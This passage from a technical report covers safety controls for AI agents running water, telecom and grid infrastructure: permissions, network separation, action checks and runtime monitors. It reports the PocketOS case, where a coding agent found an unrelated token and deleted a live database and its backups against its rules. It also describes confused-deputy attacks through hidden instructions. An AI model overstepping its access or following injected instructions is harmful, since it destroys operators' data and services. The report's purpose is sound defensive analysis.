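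Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call this a verification gap and give two reasons for it. First, agents often lack the information needed to judge whether an answer is suitable. A company's knowledge may be scattered across departments, too confidential to send to an outside model, or written in a private programming language that barely appears in the model's training data. Second, companies have no automated way to check that a result does what they intended. Software tests catch some faults, but a program can pass them all and still do the wrong job.

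People do the final checks, and one safety-regulated company required two evaluators for code review. Checking gets harder as agents produce more work. Agents were more useful where companies could limit the task and check the result. One company reported that its code-review agents cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours.

The evidence for the gap is fairly thin. Eight of the companies reported no experiments beyond what they already used, so their agents may not have been capable of more. The researchers relied on participants' accounts and recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI. The findings also come from software engineering, where tests do part of the checking. A control room has fewer automatic checks for decisions such as those about maintenance, so the gap may well be wider there, but the study provides no evidence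 on this.

### Testing again after a change

A test covers one version of an agent. An operator that changes the model, the prompt (the written instructions the model receives) or a tool has to show that the earlier results still hold, which engineers call requalification.

Operators of critical infrastructure already do something similar with safety systems. Lundteigen describes "management of change", in which a team looks for any reason not to make a proposed change, even a new setpoint or a firmware upgrade. The team may have to return to an earlier stage of the system's life, such as the original risk assessment. Lundteigen warns that an upgrade can invalidate reliability data from earlier use in the field.

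How much retesting an agent needs depends on what changed. A new model can affect every answer, so the utility should repeat every stage of testing, starting with the recorded cases. Nobody can tell in advance which answers a new sentence in the prompt will affect, so the utility should at least rerun all the recorded cases and simulations. A change to a tool can cause errors even when the agent stays the same. If an update makes the flow meter's software report litres instead of cubic metres, the agent may misread every value by a factor of a thousand. Tests therefore need to include the real connection to the tool.

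Some evidence can remain valid after a change. Cuneo and colleagues give the example of a bank whose assistant starts reading bills from a new source. The bank has to repeat its security, privacy and quality checks, but it can keep its evidence about payments if the payment steps have not changed. They also recommend a targeted reassessment when costs, legal obligations or the scale of use change.

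Engineers should compare the old and new versions case by case, because versions with the same failure rate can fail in different ways. If each fails 6 of 300 cases, but the old version's failures were untidy schedules and the new version's are burst mains, the utility is worse off with the new version. The old version can stay in service while the new one runs in shadow on the same data, provided the supplier keeps the old one available. One company in the interview study needed earlier model versions to reproduce past results, so their availability became an issue for its supplier contracts.

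An operator can't retest after a change it doesn't know about. At a minimum, its contract should require the supplier to disclose:

- the exact model version and who developed it
- any planned change to the model, prompt, tools or settings, early enough for the operator to test it
- known weaknesses and test results, including failures
- how long each version will remain available

A supplier that rents its model needs the same promises from the model's developer. Sometimes a supplier will have to make a change without notice, for example to fix a security flaw. In that case, the operator could accept the change immediately and return the agent to advisory use until the tests are finished.

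A yearly certificate can't replace these tests. If an assessor certifies the pump agent in January and the supplier replaces its model in March, then for the next ten months the certificate describes an agent that is no longer in use. Periodic reviews are still useful for finding changes that nobody reports, such as staff gradually relying on the agent for new purposes. Safety engineers use both methods. Lundteigen gives five years as an example interval between reviews of a working safety system, but management of change applies throughout.

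Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification for agents, as in aviation, where more dangerous functions need stronger evidence. This could help a small waterworks that can't do tens of thousands of test runs, as long as the certificate specifies the version and conditions tested and lapses when either changes.

### The deployment record

To know which tests to repeat, an operator needs a record of what the earlier ones were meant to prove. In AI-GRACE, Cuneo and colleagues propose a minimum record with nine parts. For the pump agent, they would contain:

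1. **Charter:** the agent's purpose, its exclusions, and a comparison with an alternative such as ordinary automation
2. **Obligations:** the laws, contracts and policies that apply
3. **Risks:** how each failure could happen, and who decides what to do about it
4. **Required capabilities:** what the utility needs, such as a limit on pump starts, and how to prove that it works
5. **Capability fit:** whether existing systems meet those needs, and the evidence for this
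6. **Design:** how the agent, data, pumps and controls connect
7. **Operating envelope:** what the agent may do, for how long, and when it needs approval
8. **Decision:** who authorised or refused the agent, and which problems remain
9. **Reuse:** evidence from earlier projects, and what would invalidate it

The assessment of capability fit is the most useful part for requalification. It rates each capability as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. A "sufficient" rating applies only to the version, workload and dependencies covered by the evidence, so after a model change the utility would have to treat many of its earlier results as "not yet demonstrated".

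Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional bank that wants an assistant to explain accounts and arrange payments. In one test, someone changes the recipient after the customer has approved a payment, and the bank's systems must reject the altered payment. In another, the connection fails just after a payment has gone through, and the software must check what happened instead of paying again. The bank's existing payment systems work well, but it has no evidence about their connection to the assistant, so it authorises engineering work and tests but not deployment.

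The same distinction matters to a utility whose pumps and agent have each passed their own tests, because the connection between them could still fail. A later period without incidents would not settle the matter either, and Cuneo and colleagues point out that it counts as evidence only if the operator's monitoring could have revealed a failure. They have not validated AI-GRACE in a real organisation. They suggest comparing it with existing practice on matched deployments and having independent reviewers look for requirements that each method missed.

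## Identity, permissions and network separation

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. This limits what the agent can do if it behaves differently than it tended to in testing. The water utility can't be sure how its pump agent would respond to an attacker's instructions, but if the agent's credentials don't work on the chlorine controls, it can't change the dose, whatever its instructions.

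### How an agent gets access

A system that receives a command has to authenticate the sender (establish who it is) and authorise the command (decide whether that sender may give it). ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A key is a long secret number that the agent's software uses to sign requests, and the receiving system can verify the signature without knowing the secret. The harness should hold the key and keep it out of the model's input, because a model can repeat anything in its input.

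CISA and its partners advise operators to log AI systems under identities distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. ASD's ACSC adds that systems should deny access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. This rule makes the agent register a working control, because unregistered agents can't log in.

A stolen key that doesn't expire works until someone cancels it, so the agencies prefer credentials that expire when the job is finished, with new ones for each high-impact action. A copy of a ten-minute credential left in a log file will probably have expired before an attacker finds it. Short lifetimes help much less if the attacker controls the agent's computer and can keep requesting new credentials. The agent also loses its access if the service that issues the credentials fails.

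The agencies suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. At the mobile operator, one agent could investigate faults with read-only access, and a second could restart nodes. An attacker might hide instructions in the alarms and logs that the first agent reads, but that agent can't restart anything. The second agent should accept only a node's name and a fixed command, because free text could carry the attacker's instructions to it. Read access still needs limits. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams and other engineering records have lasting value to attackers.

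Some systems check permissions once, when the agent starts, and store the result. Suppose the restart agent starts at 1 a.m. with permission to restart a certain node. At 2 a.m. an engineer moves a hospital's connections to that node and withdraws the permission. Ten minutes later, the agent restarts the node because its software still uses the stored result.

Attackers can exploit stored permissions. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an organisation gives a scheduling component broad access when its customer-support agent starts. An attacker takes over the component, uses its stored permissions to reach account-management functions, then moves on to the billing and refund agents. The agencies recommend that a central service authorise every request while the agent is running. The extra check may take a fraction of a second, which hardly matters for a restart that takes minutes.

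### The confused deputy

In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker is not authorised to approve payments but the agent is, so the attacker uses carefully worded requests to get it to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because the log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work.

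Since the 1980s, computer scientists have used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Language models are especially vulnerable to this because they receive both instructions and data as text. For example, an invoice that falsely states that a manager has already approved it could influence what an agent does next.

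An organisation can reduce the problem by attaching the requester's permissions to each request, so that the agent can do only what both of them may do:

$$P_{\text{allowed}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{requester}}$$

The symbol $\cap$ means the permissions that are in both sets. If a junior buyer may ask for quotes but not approve payments, the agent can't approve payments when it works for him. This rule would have stopped the attacker in the example, provided the payment system could identify the minor tool as the source of the request.

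Requiring both the requester and the agent to have permission for an action gives no protection if the finance director asks the agent to process an invoice containing hidden instructions to make a false payment. Both may approve payments, so the payment goes through. The organisation therefore also has to narrow the agent's own permissions, for example to small payments to suppliers already on file, and prevent the agent from widening them. ASD's ACSC advises against letting agents change their own privileges, or delegate work without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. An infrastructure agent that starts work when an alarm sounds has no requester, so only its own permissions limit what it can do.

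### A permission list for a restart agent

The mobile operator could write its restart agent's permissions as a short list. The entries below are invented, and suitable numbers would depend on the network.

| Item | Reading | Restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Show alarms, logs, memory use and session counts | Restart, with no other options |
| Equipment | All nodes in the core network | Six data-session nodes, N-11 to N-16 |
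| Hours | Any time | 01:00 to 05:00 |
| Limit | 60 queries a minute | One restart an hour across all six nodes |
| Credential | Lasts one hour | Lasts ten minutes and names one node |
| Permission expires | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |

The agent can take only the actions on a list of permitted actions, so it can't change a node's settings or install software. A gateway, which is a computer between the agent and the nodes, enforces the list.

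At 02:10 the agent finds that N-12's memory is full and proposes a restart. The harness requests a credential for N-12. The identity service confirms that the agent's certificate is valid and that the agent is on the register, then issues a credential that expires at 02:20. The harness sends it to the gateway with the command. The gateway verifies the credential and checks the command, the node, the time and the list's expiry date. It also confirms that there has been no restart in the past hour. Every check passes, so the gateway forwards the command and records the restart.

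At 02:40 N-14 develops the same fault, and the agent proposes restarting that node too. The credential, command, equipment and hours are all permitted, but the gateway has a record of a restart half an hour earlier, so it refuses the request and alerts the engineer on duty. If two nodes run out of memory within half an hour, they may well share a cause that restarts won't fix. However, refusing the restart means that N-14 may fail to serve customers until the engineer responds.

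These limits let the operator work out the most damage the agent could do through the gateway. Even if an attacker controls the agent completely, it can restart at most four nodes in one night. This holds only if the gateway counts the restarts. If each copy of the agent kept its own count, two copies could carry out eight restarts in a night, enough to reach all six nodes.

The list can't show whether a permitted restart is a good idea, for example when N-12 has just taken on extra traffic. It is also useless if the agent can find another credential and bypass the gateway to reach the nodes.

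### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, found such a credential. The company's founder describes the incident in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

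The agent searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete storage. The agent used the token in a single command, which took nine seconds to delete PocketOS's live database and the backups on the same volume.

Crane wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Crane and Railway's chief executive both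 said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says project tokens can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious.

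A token limited to staging would have kept the agent away from the live database. But PocketOS probably needed to manage domains for its live services too, and the limits on Abdelwahab's list mostly restrict where a token works rather than what it can do. A project token for the live environment might therefore have allowed the same deletion. A token that could change domains but not delete storage would have prevented it. PocketOS could also have kept the token out of files the agent could read.

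Written rules didn't prevent the deletion. According to Crane, both Cursor's and PocketOS's instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless someone asked for them. When he questioned it afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. A Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a volume another customer had lost on 13 April. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes. This works for stored data but not for valve commands, which an operator can't hold back for two days.

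A narrower token wouldn't help if the agent's task required dangerous access. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on his new laptop led the software to treat the live system as duplicates it could delete. It erased the network, the services and a database with years of course material, which he later restored with help from Amazon's cloud business. He had let the agent both prepare the changes and carry them out. A separate permission for deletion would at least have forced it to ask first.

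### Keeping office IT and OT apart

Operators have long protected OT by limiting the routes into it. They divide their networks into zones and use firewalls to control traffic between them. Many place a "demilitarised zone" between office IT and OT, with servers that both sides can use without connecting directly to each other. Staff who need to reach OT first log into a closely controlled computer called a jump host.

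Giving an agent a permanent connection from the office network to the plant can undo the separation between the two. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to have operational technology (OT) push data out to the AI system. Any new route into OT needs approval and should go through the existing demilitarised zone or jump host. The agencies prefer one-way transfer for data going to business networks.

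In its strictest form, a one-way link is hardware with a transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the other. The water utility could send reservoir levels to its pump agent through one every minute. An attacker who took over the agent couldn't send anything back through the link. But the agent couldn't ask for a missing reading or change a schedule either, so an engineer would have to enter its proposals by hand. The link would offer no protection if she entered a bad one without checking it.

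| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link from OT | Analyse the data it receives and give advice | Follow-up queries and closed-loop use |
| Exchange server between the networks | Leave a schedule that OT software collects and checks | Some speed, and changes in any form the engineers didn't plan for |
| Agent hosted inside OT | Query equipment quickly, and act if it has permission | Money and staff time, and the barrier between the agent and the controllers |
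| Agent hosted in an outside cloud | Use large models without the operator buying computers | Some control over data, and the agent itself when the connection fails |

The exchange server would suit the pump agent if the utility moved the agent to closed-loop use. The agent would leave a file of start times in the demilitarised zone and software in OT would collect it, so the agent would never need to log into OT. That software would accept only start times within the agreed limits. Restarting a mobile node is more urgent, so collecting a file every fifteen minutes might be too slow.

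Separation can also cut an agent off from data it needs to be useful. Krans and Idzikowski give the example of a changed welder on a production line, which creates electrical noise that makes another machine fail now and then. An agent could find the connection only if it had data from both machines. They argue that agents need open access to data from across a plant, but recognise that every new connection gives attackers another way in. One-way links resolve much of this conflict for agents that only give advice, because the agent can receive data from many zones but cannot send commands to any. However, somebody has to decide in advance which data to send, and might leave out data that turns out to matter, such as the welder's.

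Transferring data can overload a plant network. In a fictional assessment of AI for generator maintenance, CISA and its partners require data collection to use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. Krans and Idzikowski point out that a nearby computer responds faster than a distant one, which matters for checking images on a production line but much less for studying months of maintenance records. Local hosting keeps sensitive data inside the plant, but it costs more and is harder to run. A small waterworks might reasonably rent a cloud model to read exported records, as long as it could manage without the model during an internet outage.

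Many older controllers can't check who sent a command. Krans and Idzikowski recommend putting a secure gateway in front of such equipment. The gateway could also enforce a permission list, but it is another device that the operator must maintain and that can fail.

The joint guidance on OT is voluntary and gives no measurements of how much each arrangement reduces the risk. BP and several sellers of network security products contributed to it. Its preference for one-way transfer is still persuasive, because the link physically cannot carry data in the other direction, however an agent behaves.

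### Outside tools and connectors

An operator that controls its own networks carefully may still connect an agent to third-party software. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a genuine one. Agents choose tools partly by their written descriptions, and more often pick those with persuasive wording. Some tools also load new code while they run, and an earlier review can't have covered that code.

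The agencies recommend keeping an approved list of tools and versions and regularly checking that they are still secure. The mobile operator could test each new version before adding it to the list.

Railway offers a connector built for agents. Abdelwahab explains that a user approves the connection in a web browser and selects the projects it covers. The connector has a fixed set of tools, and its tokens are short-lived and never stored on the user's disk. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong service, so his conclusion that an agent can't go rogue through the connector is too strong. The PocketOS agent bypassed such protections by sending a command directly with an old token. A safer connector therefore adds little protection until the operator finds and cancels the credentials it replaces.

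Suppliers can also open routes into OT. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise operators to ask whether the product can work on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to insist on being able to switch off the AI features. Otherwise, a routine controller replacement could create a connection that bypasses the demilitarised zone.

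### US work on identity standards

NIST is studying how organisations could use existing standards to identify agents and control their access. A draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes a possible project. The NIST centre behind the paper builds example systems from commercially available products. NIST published the paper on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April (NIST, 2026).

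The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk by one of the paper's writers. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and invites feedback on further material as it appears on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

In a later post based on the comments, NIST observes that many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades. The PocketOS case is an example. People were leaving passwords that gave broad access in files long before agents existed, but an agent can search for one and use it before anybody notices.

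The law firm Pillsbury says the project may lead to a demonstration of agents working across databases and other business systems. NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and buyers, but its work on agents may be less useful in a plant, since CISA and its partners find that international AI standards are mostly designed for IT. A standard for agent certificates won't enable a twenty-year-old pump controller to check those certificates, so a waterworks would still need a gateway to do it.

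## Checking an action before it is carried out

The mobile operator's permission list lets its agent restart node N-12 at night, even if N-12 has just taken on a hospital's traffic. An action check can catch some of these cases. Separate, rule-based software tests the proposed action, which is carried out only if it passes. The result depends on the condition of the plant or network at that moment, whereas a permission stays the same until someone changes it.

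### From proposal to decision

A full check has five steps:

1. The agent proposes one action in a fixed format, such as "open line 7".
2. Separate software reads the current state of the equipment, including anything already out of service.
3. It predicts the state after the action.
4. It compares the prediction with fixed limits.
5. It passes the action to the equipment, refuses it, or refers it to a person.

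The language model is involved only in the first step. The other steps run on ordinary software, which engineers can test against a specification.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a prototype that checks an agent's commands to a power grid before they are carried out. The agent can propose changing a generator's output, opening a line, cutting off part of the demand, or doing nothing. The software first rejects any command that names a line that doesn't exist or contains a number outside the permitted range. It then applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates how much power would flow through each line. To pass, the command must leave the grid in one piece, keep every line and generator within its rating, and keep cuts in demand within set limits, with separate limits for critical customers.

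If the action would break any limits, the software withholds it, lists those limits, and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller. The agent has no credentials for the equipment itself. The software also checks decisions to do nothing, because leaving an overloaded grid alone doesn't make it safe.

Rafy tested the prototype on a standard model grid with 14 nodes and 20 lines. He replaced the language model with a program that picked actions at random and was set to favour unsafe ones. In 500 trials, it proposed 421 unsafe actions. Software that checked only the format of the commands released all 421, because they were correctly written, while the full check released none. The full check also released every safe action, and 95% of decisions took less than half a millisecond, although a national grid would need a much larger calculation.

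Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions counted as unsafe and which to release. As he points out, the count of zero unsafe actions released shows only that the software follows its own rules, and it would be zero even if the model described a real grid poorly.

### Three lines carrying 180 MW

The choice of limits matters as much as the calculation. Suppose three equal parallel lines, each rated 100 MW, carry 180 MW to a city, or 60 MW each. An agent proposes taking one out of service so that a crew can replace a cracked insulator. The other two would then carry 90 MW each, which is within their rating, so a check that covers only the next few minutes would pass the action.

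Grid operators normally also require the network to survive the sudden loss of any one component, a rule called N-1. If lightning knocked out one of the two remaining lines, the other would have to carry the full 180 MW. It would overheat, its protective relay would probably disconnect it, and the city would have lost all three lines.

A check that includes this rule has to run a second calculation. If $F$ is the total flow, $m$ is the number of equal lines left after the action, and $R$ is the rating of each, it requires

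$$\frac{F}{m-1} \le R$$

Here 180/(2 − 1) = 180 MW, which is more than 100 MW, so the action fails the check. Many lines can briefly carry more than their normal rating, but 180 MW would still be far over the limit of a line that could take 130 MW for fifteen minutes.

A refusal is more useful if it includes the reason. If it states that the last line would be overloaded by 80 MW, the agent can propose first raising the output of power stations on the city's side by 80 MW. The three lines would then carry 100 MW in total, and the crew could start work. In a real network, lines differ and power divides among them according to their electrical properties, so the software has to simulate the loss of each component in turn.

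Rafy's prototype checks a single action against only the grid's present state. Rafy leaves the analysis of further failures to future work, so the prototype would allow the agent to disconnect the first line.

### Rules, simulation and a backup controller

Some checks are fixed rules that don't need a prediction. For example, a waterworks could reject any command to start a pump within ten minutes of its last start. Engineers can write such a rule in an afternoon and test it completely. However, they can only write rules for dangers they have thought of, and a rule strict enough to be safe in every situation is often stricter than most situations require. The rule "Never disconnect a line above 50 MW" would have stopped the crew at 60 MW even on a grid with plenty of spare lines.

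Simulation is more flexible than rules because it can assess an action that nobody listed beforehand. An operator may have used a simulator to test the agent before deployment, but here the simulator starts from live measurements and runs each time the agent proposes an action. Simulation takes longer than checking a rule, and its results are only as accurate as its model of the plant.

Neither method supplies a replacement when it rejects an action. If the agent proposes a bad pump schedule and the check rejects it, the reservoir keeps draining until somebody supplies a better one. The Simplex design uses a second controller to provide the replacement. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) credit Simplex with pioneering the idea that a simple, well-verified controller can override a more capable one that engineers trust less.

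At the waterworks, the agent would normally set the pump schedule. The backup might be a program that turns on every pump until the reservoir is full. This program wastes electricity, but engineers can verify it. Monitoring software compares the state of the reservoir with the range of states from which the backup can still recover, and hands control to the backup before the reservoir leaves that range. If the pumps need twenty minutes to reach full flow, a handover when the reservoir is five minutes from empty is too late.

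Engineers can express "early enough" as a barrier condition. Let $x[k]$ be the state of the plant at step $k$, and let $h(x)$ be a safety margin, with $h(x) \ge 0$ meaning "safe". The check accepts an action only if

$$h(x[k+1]) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x[k]), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

This means the margin can shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ in one step. The plant can approach its limit, but must do so more slowly as it gets closer. If the plant starts with a margin of $h(x[0]) \ge 0$ and meets the condition at every step, then after $k$ steps the margin is still at least $(1-\gamma)^k h(x[0])$, which is never negative.

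Suppose the reservoir must stay at least 40% full, so $h$ is the level minus 40. The town uses 10 percentage points an hour, each pump adds 5, and the utility has chosen $\gamma = 0.2$ with hourly steps.

| Level now | Margin | Lowest level allowed in an hour | Pumps needed | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 80% | None | 80% |
| 80% | 40 | 72% | One | 75% |
| 60% | 20 | 56% | Two | 60% |

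With $\gamma = 1$, the condition would require only that the next level be 40% or higher. The agent could then leave both pumps off until the reservoir reached 40%, when both would have to start at once. If one failed to start, the level would drop below the minimum within the hour. A smaller $\gamma$ gives staff more time to deal with such a fault but leaves the agent less freedom to wait for cheap electricity. If the level has already fallen to 35%, the margin is −5 and the condition requires a margin of at least −4 an hour later, so the level must rise.

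The guarantee holds only if at least one action always meets the condition. If a main bursts and the reservoir loses 25 points an hour, two pumps cannot keep up, and the check would have to reject every schedule. The utility needs a different response for that case, such as closing the valve to the damaged section.

Control engineers developed these methods for machines whose behaviour can be described by equations, and the methods still have limited use with language-model agents. Al-Refai and colleagues list the weak integration of formal verification and runtime monitoring among the gaps common to all four engineering fields they surveyed.

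### Agents that run grid studies

Grid engineers already use simulation to find out whether a network could withstand a planned outage or a failure. Some developers now let agents run these simulations. This use is advisory, and the agent chooses what to simulate and explains the result, whereas in an action check separate software does both.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes work at RTE, the French transmission grid operator, to connect agents to pypowsybl, a simulation program that RTE uses internally. The open-source connector, pypowsybl-mcp, gives agents 34 tools for tasks such as loading a network, changing it, calculating flows and running an N-1 analysis. It keeps the network loaded between calls, because a study usually involves changing one case many times, and it can export the work as a program that a colleague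 can inspect.

The results of a large study can be too long for a model to process, so the connector filters and condenses them, and the agent can request the details. This is necessary but needs care, because an engineer who reads only the agent's summary will miss an important overload if either the filter or the model leaves it out.

RTE has built the connector but has barely begun to evaluate it. In preliminary tests on standard networks and on RTE's own full-size grids, an agent completed an N-1 analysis in several steps. Picault and Goubet report no success rate. They plan to test the tools without an agent, then whole studies carried out by agents, and finally the system's usefulness to RTE's staff. They also want to vary the tools by role, so that planners could alter the grid's structure in the model but staff who run the grid from day to day could not.

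Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, provide many more measurements. They connected a language model to a simulation of the Greek transmission grid, with 35 nodes and 46 lines, and put a layer of ordinary software between the two. The layer enforces four rules:

- The agent can use only the nine tools on a fixed list.
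- It must finish within a set number of steps, normally five.
- Certain tools run only after a person approves that exact request, and the approval expires after five minutes.
- The layer itself inserts the simulation's results into the answer, with units and times, and withholds any answer in which the model has written its own numbers.

The researchers ran 118 tasks five times each, including requests with missing data and attempts to mislead the agent. All four rules held in all 590 runs, and the agent completed 93.7% of the tasks. In a separate comparison of four models, the rules held in all 1,416 runs, while task success rates varied between models. The layer's checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to requests that took about two seconds or more. The runs are good evidence that software outside the model can enforce such rules whichever model an operator uses. They are weaker evidence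 of how often the rules would hold in a control room, because the researchers generated the tasks from templates and repeated them.

Without the layer, the same model carried out all 45 runs that needed approval, though none had been approved. This was almost inevitable, since removing the layer also removed the approval step. A more informative result is that the proportion of answers with properly supported numbers fell to 39.2%.

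The three tools that required approval in these tests started a simulation of line outages or a forecast, and none could switch real equipment. The test program gave the approvals automatically, so the experiment shows that the tools are blocked without approval, but not whether a person would approve the right actions.

The agent's remaining mistakes show why a study an agent runs can't replace an action check. In 11 of 310 ordinary analysis runs, it chose the wrong tool or the wrong details, such as the solar power forecast instead of the wind one, or the grid at the neighbouring hour. The numbers in its answers were real results, but for a different question. In three other runs, the agent proposed simulating the loss of one line when asked to simulate the loss of two. With the three lines to the city, the same mistake would give 90 MW on each remaining line and hide the overload.

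The layer shows the source and time beside each result, so an attentive engineer could notice such an error. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test this in a simulated control room by comparing people working with and without the assistant. An operator that wants to check proposed actions should have separate software, not the agent, choose the hour and outages based on each action.

### Checks that continue during an action

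A check made before an action starts can't detect changes that happen while the action is running. Qin and colleagues studied this problem with embodied agents, which control robots. In a simulation of a robot arm on a moving base, they placed a layer of software between the agent and the robot. The layer checks each proposed action, monitors it while it runs, and can pause it, reverse it or call a person. It can also change an action instead of refusing it, for example by reducing the arm's speed when people are nearby.

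Each method went through 1,000 randomised trials for each type of task.

| Result | No controls | Checks before the action only | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions stopped | 0% | 59.5% to 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during an action | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe actions that continued | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recovery from a failure | 33.4% | 32.0% to 46.0% | 90.7% |

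Two of the three methods in the middle column stopped as many unauthorised actions as the full layer, but none of the three could respond once the robot had started moving. Infrastructure operators face the same problem with actions that take time. A pump schedule that was safe at midnight may be unsafe at 3 a.m. if a filter clogs, so the utility should keep comparing the reservoir's state with the prediction and be able to cancel the rest of the schedule.

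The 61.3% detection rate mostly results from values the researchers chose for the simulation. They set the monitor's probability of noticing a violation between 30% and 90% depending on the setting, with an average of 60%. When they raised this probability to 100% everywhere, detection rose to 96.4%. The experiment therefore shows how much an operator gains from a monitor of a given quality, but not whether such a monitor exists.

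The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases where a person came too close to the robot. Qin and colleagues had turned this detection on only in the setting designed for spaces shared with people. That may be reasonable for a robot in a closed test area, but it would be a serious mistake in any plant where a technician might walk in unexpectedly.

The program also simulated human approvals, granting or withholding them at random, and the layer blocked every high-risk action that lacked one. This confirms that the approval gate works but does not show how people would decide. The layer refused no permitted actions, but the researchers expect false refusals in real use, where the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions is less clear.

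Qin and colleagues also say that an outside check is too slow for some work. In control loops that run in less than a millisecond, they would put protection in the controller itself or in hardware, which is how a protective relay already works.

### Two earlier learning controllers

Companies gave learning software control of industrial equipment before they had agents based on language models. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes software that Google and its AI company DeepMind developed in 2016 to recommend settings for cooling data centres. Managers decided whether to follow the advice. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this advisory stage cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40%. In August 2018, Google announced that the software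 was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres, under staff supervision.

ITWeb describes a process at a data centre that resembles an action check. Every five minutes, software took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It then sent those actions from a distant computer to the data centre, where the local control system verified them. ITOps Times counts eight safety mechanisms in all.

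The direct controller improved energy use by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge*. These are Google's own figures, and comparing them with the earlier 40% is uncertain because the baselines may differ. Staff or the local controls also have time to respond to a bad cooling setting, because a data centre usually warms over minutes.

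In early 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a learning controller run a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, for 35 days. Staff had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle the task. The new controller had to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level and the product within its quality requirements, while using as much waste heat as possible. It had learned by trial and error in a simulator, where mistakes couldn't damage anything.

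ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. The companies reported that over nearly a year the controller had used 40% less steam than manual operation.

Neither controller used a language model. Each produced settings for a known set of equipment, so engineers could put an upper and lower limit on every output. An agent that can write its own commands is much harder to limit, which is a good reason to give it a short menu of actions, as Rafy did. The two cases support closed-loop use of learning software for a narrow task with firm limits, but offer little support for giving a general-purpose agent the same freedom.

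### What a check can miss

An action check can fail because its measurements are wrong. If the reservoir's level sensor sticks at 90%, the barrier condition will let the agent keep both pumps off while the reservoir empties. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) notes that Simplex designs assume that the monitor sees the true state of the plant. In general, a check needs evidence independent of the agent. The waterworks could install a second level sensor of another type, or calculate the expected level from the flow in and out.

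Old measurements cause similar problems. A check that uses a reading from ten minutes ago may approve an outage on a grid that has since lost a line. The software should reject readings older than a set limit, and its approvals should expire quickly.

The model of the plant can also be wrong. Rafy measured the effect by changing a simulated grid without updating the model his check used. When the real demand at each node differed from the measurements by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions. When every line's real rating was 20% lower than in the model, it accepted 30.09%. Errors in demand partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, whereas ratings that are all too high make every line look safer than it is. Real ratings can fall below those in the model on a hot day, when lines can't shed heat as easily.

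An operator can allow for such errors by setting the limits below the equipment's real ratings. If the limit for each of the three 100 MW lines were set at 80 MW, the check would block an action that left 90 MW on each, even without considering another failure. But the lower limits would also block some safe actions. Rafy calls this trade-off a matter of operating policy, so the engineers responsible for the grid should choose the margin, not the agent's developers.

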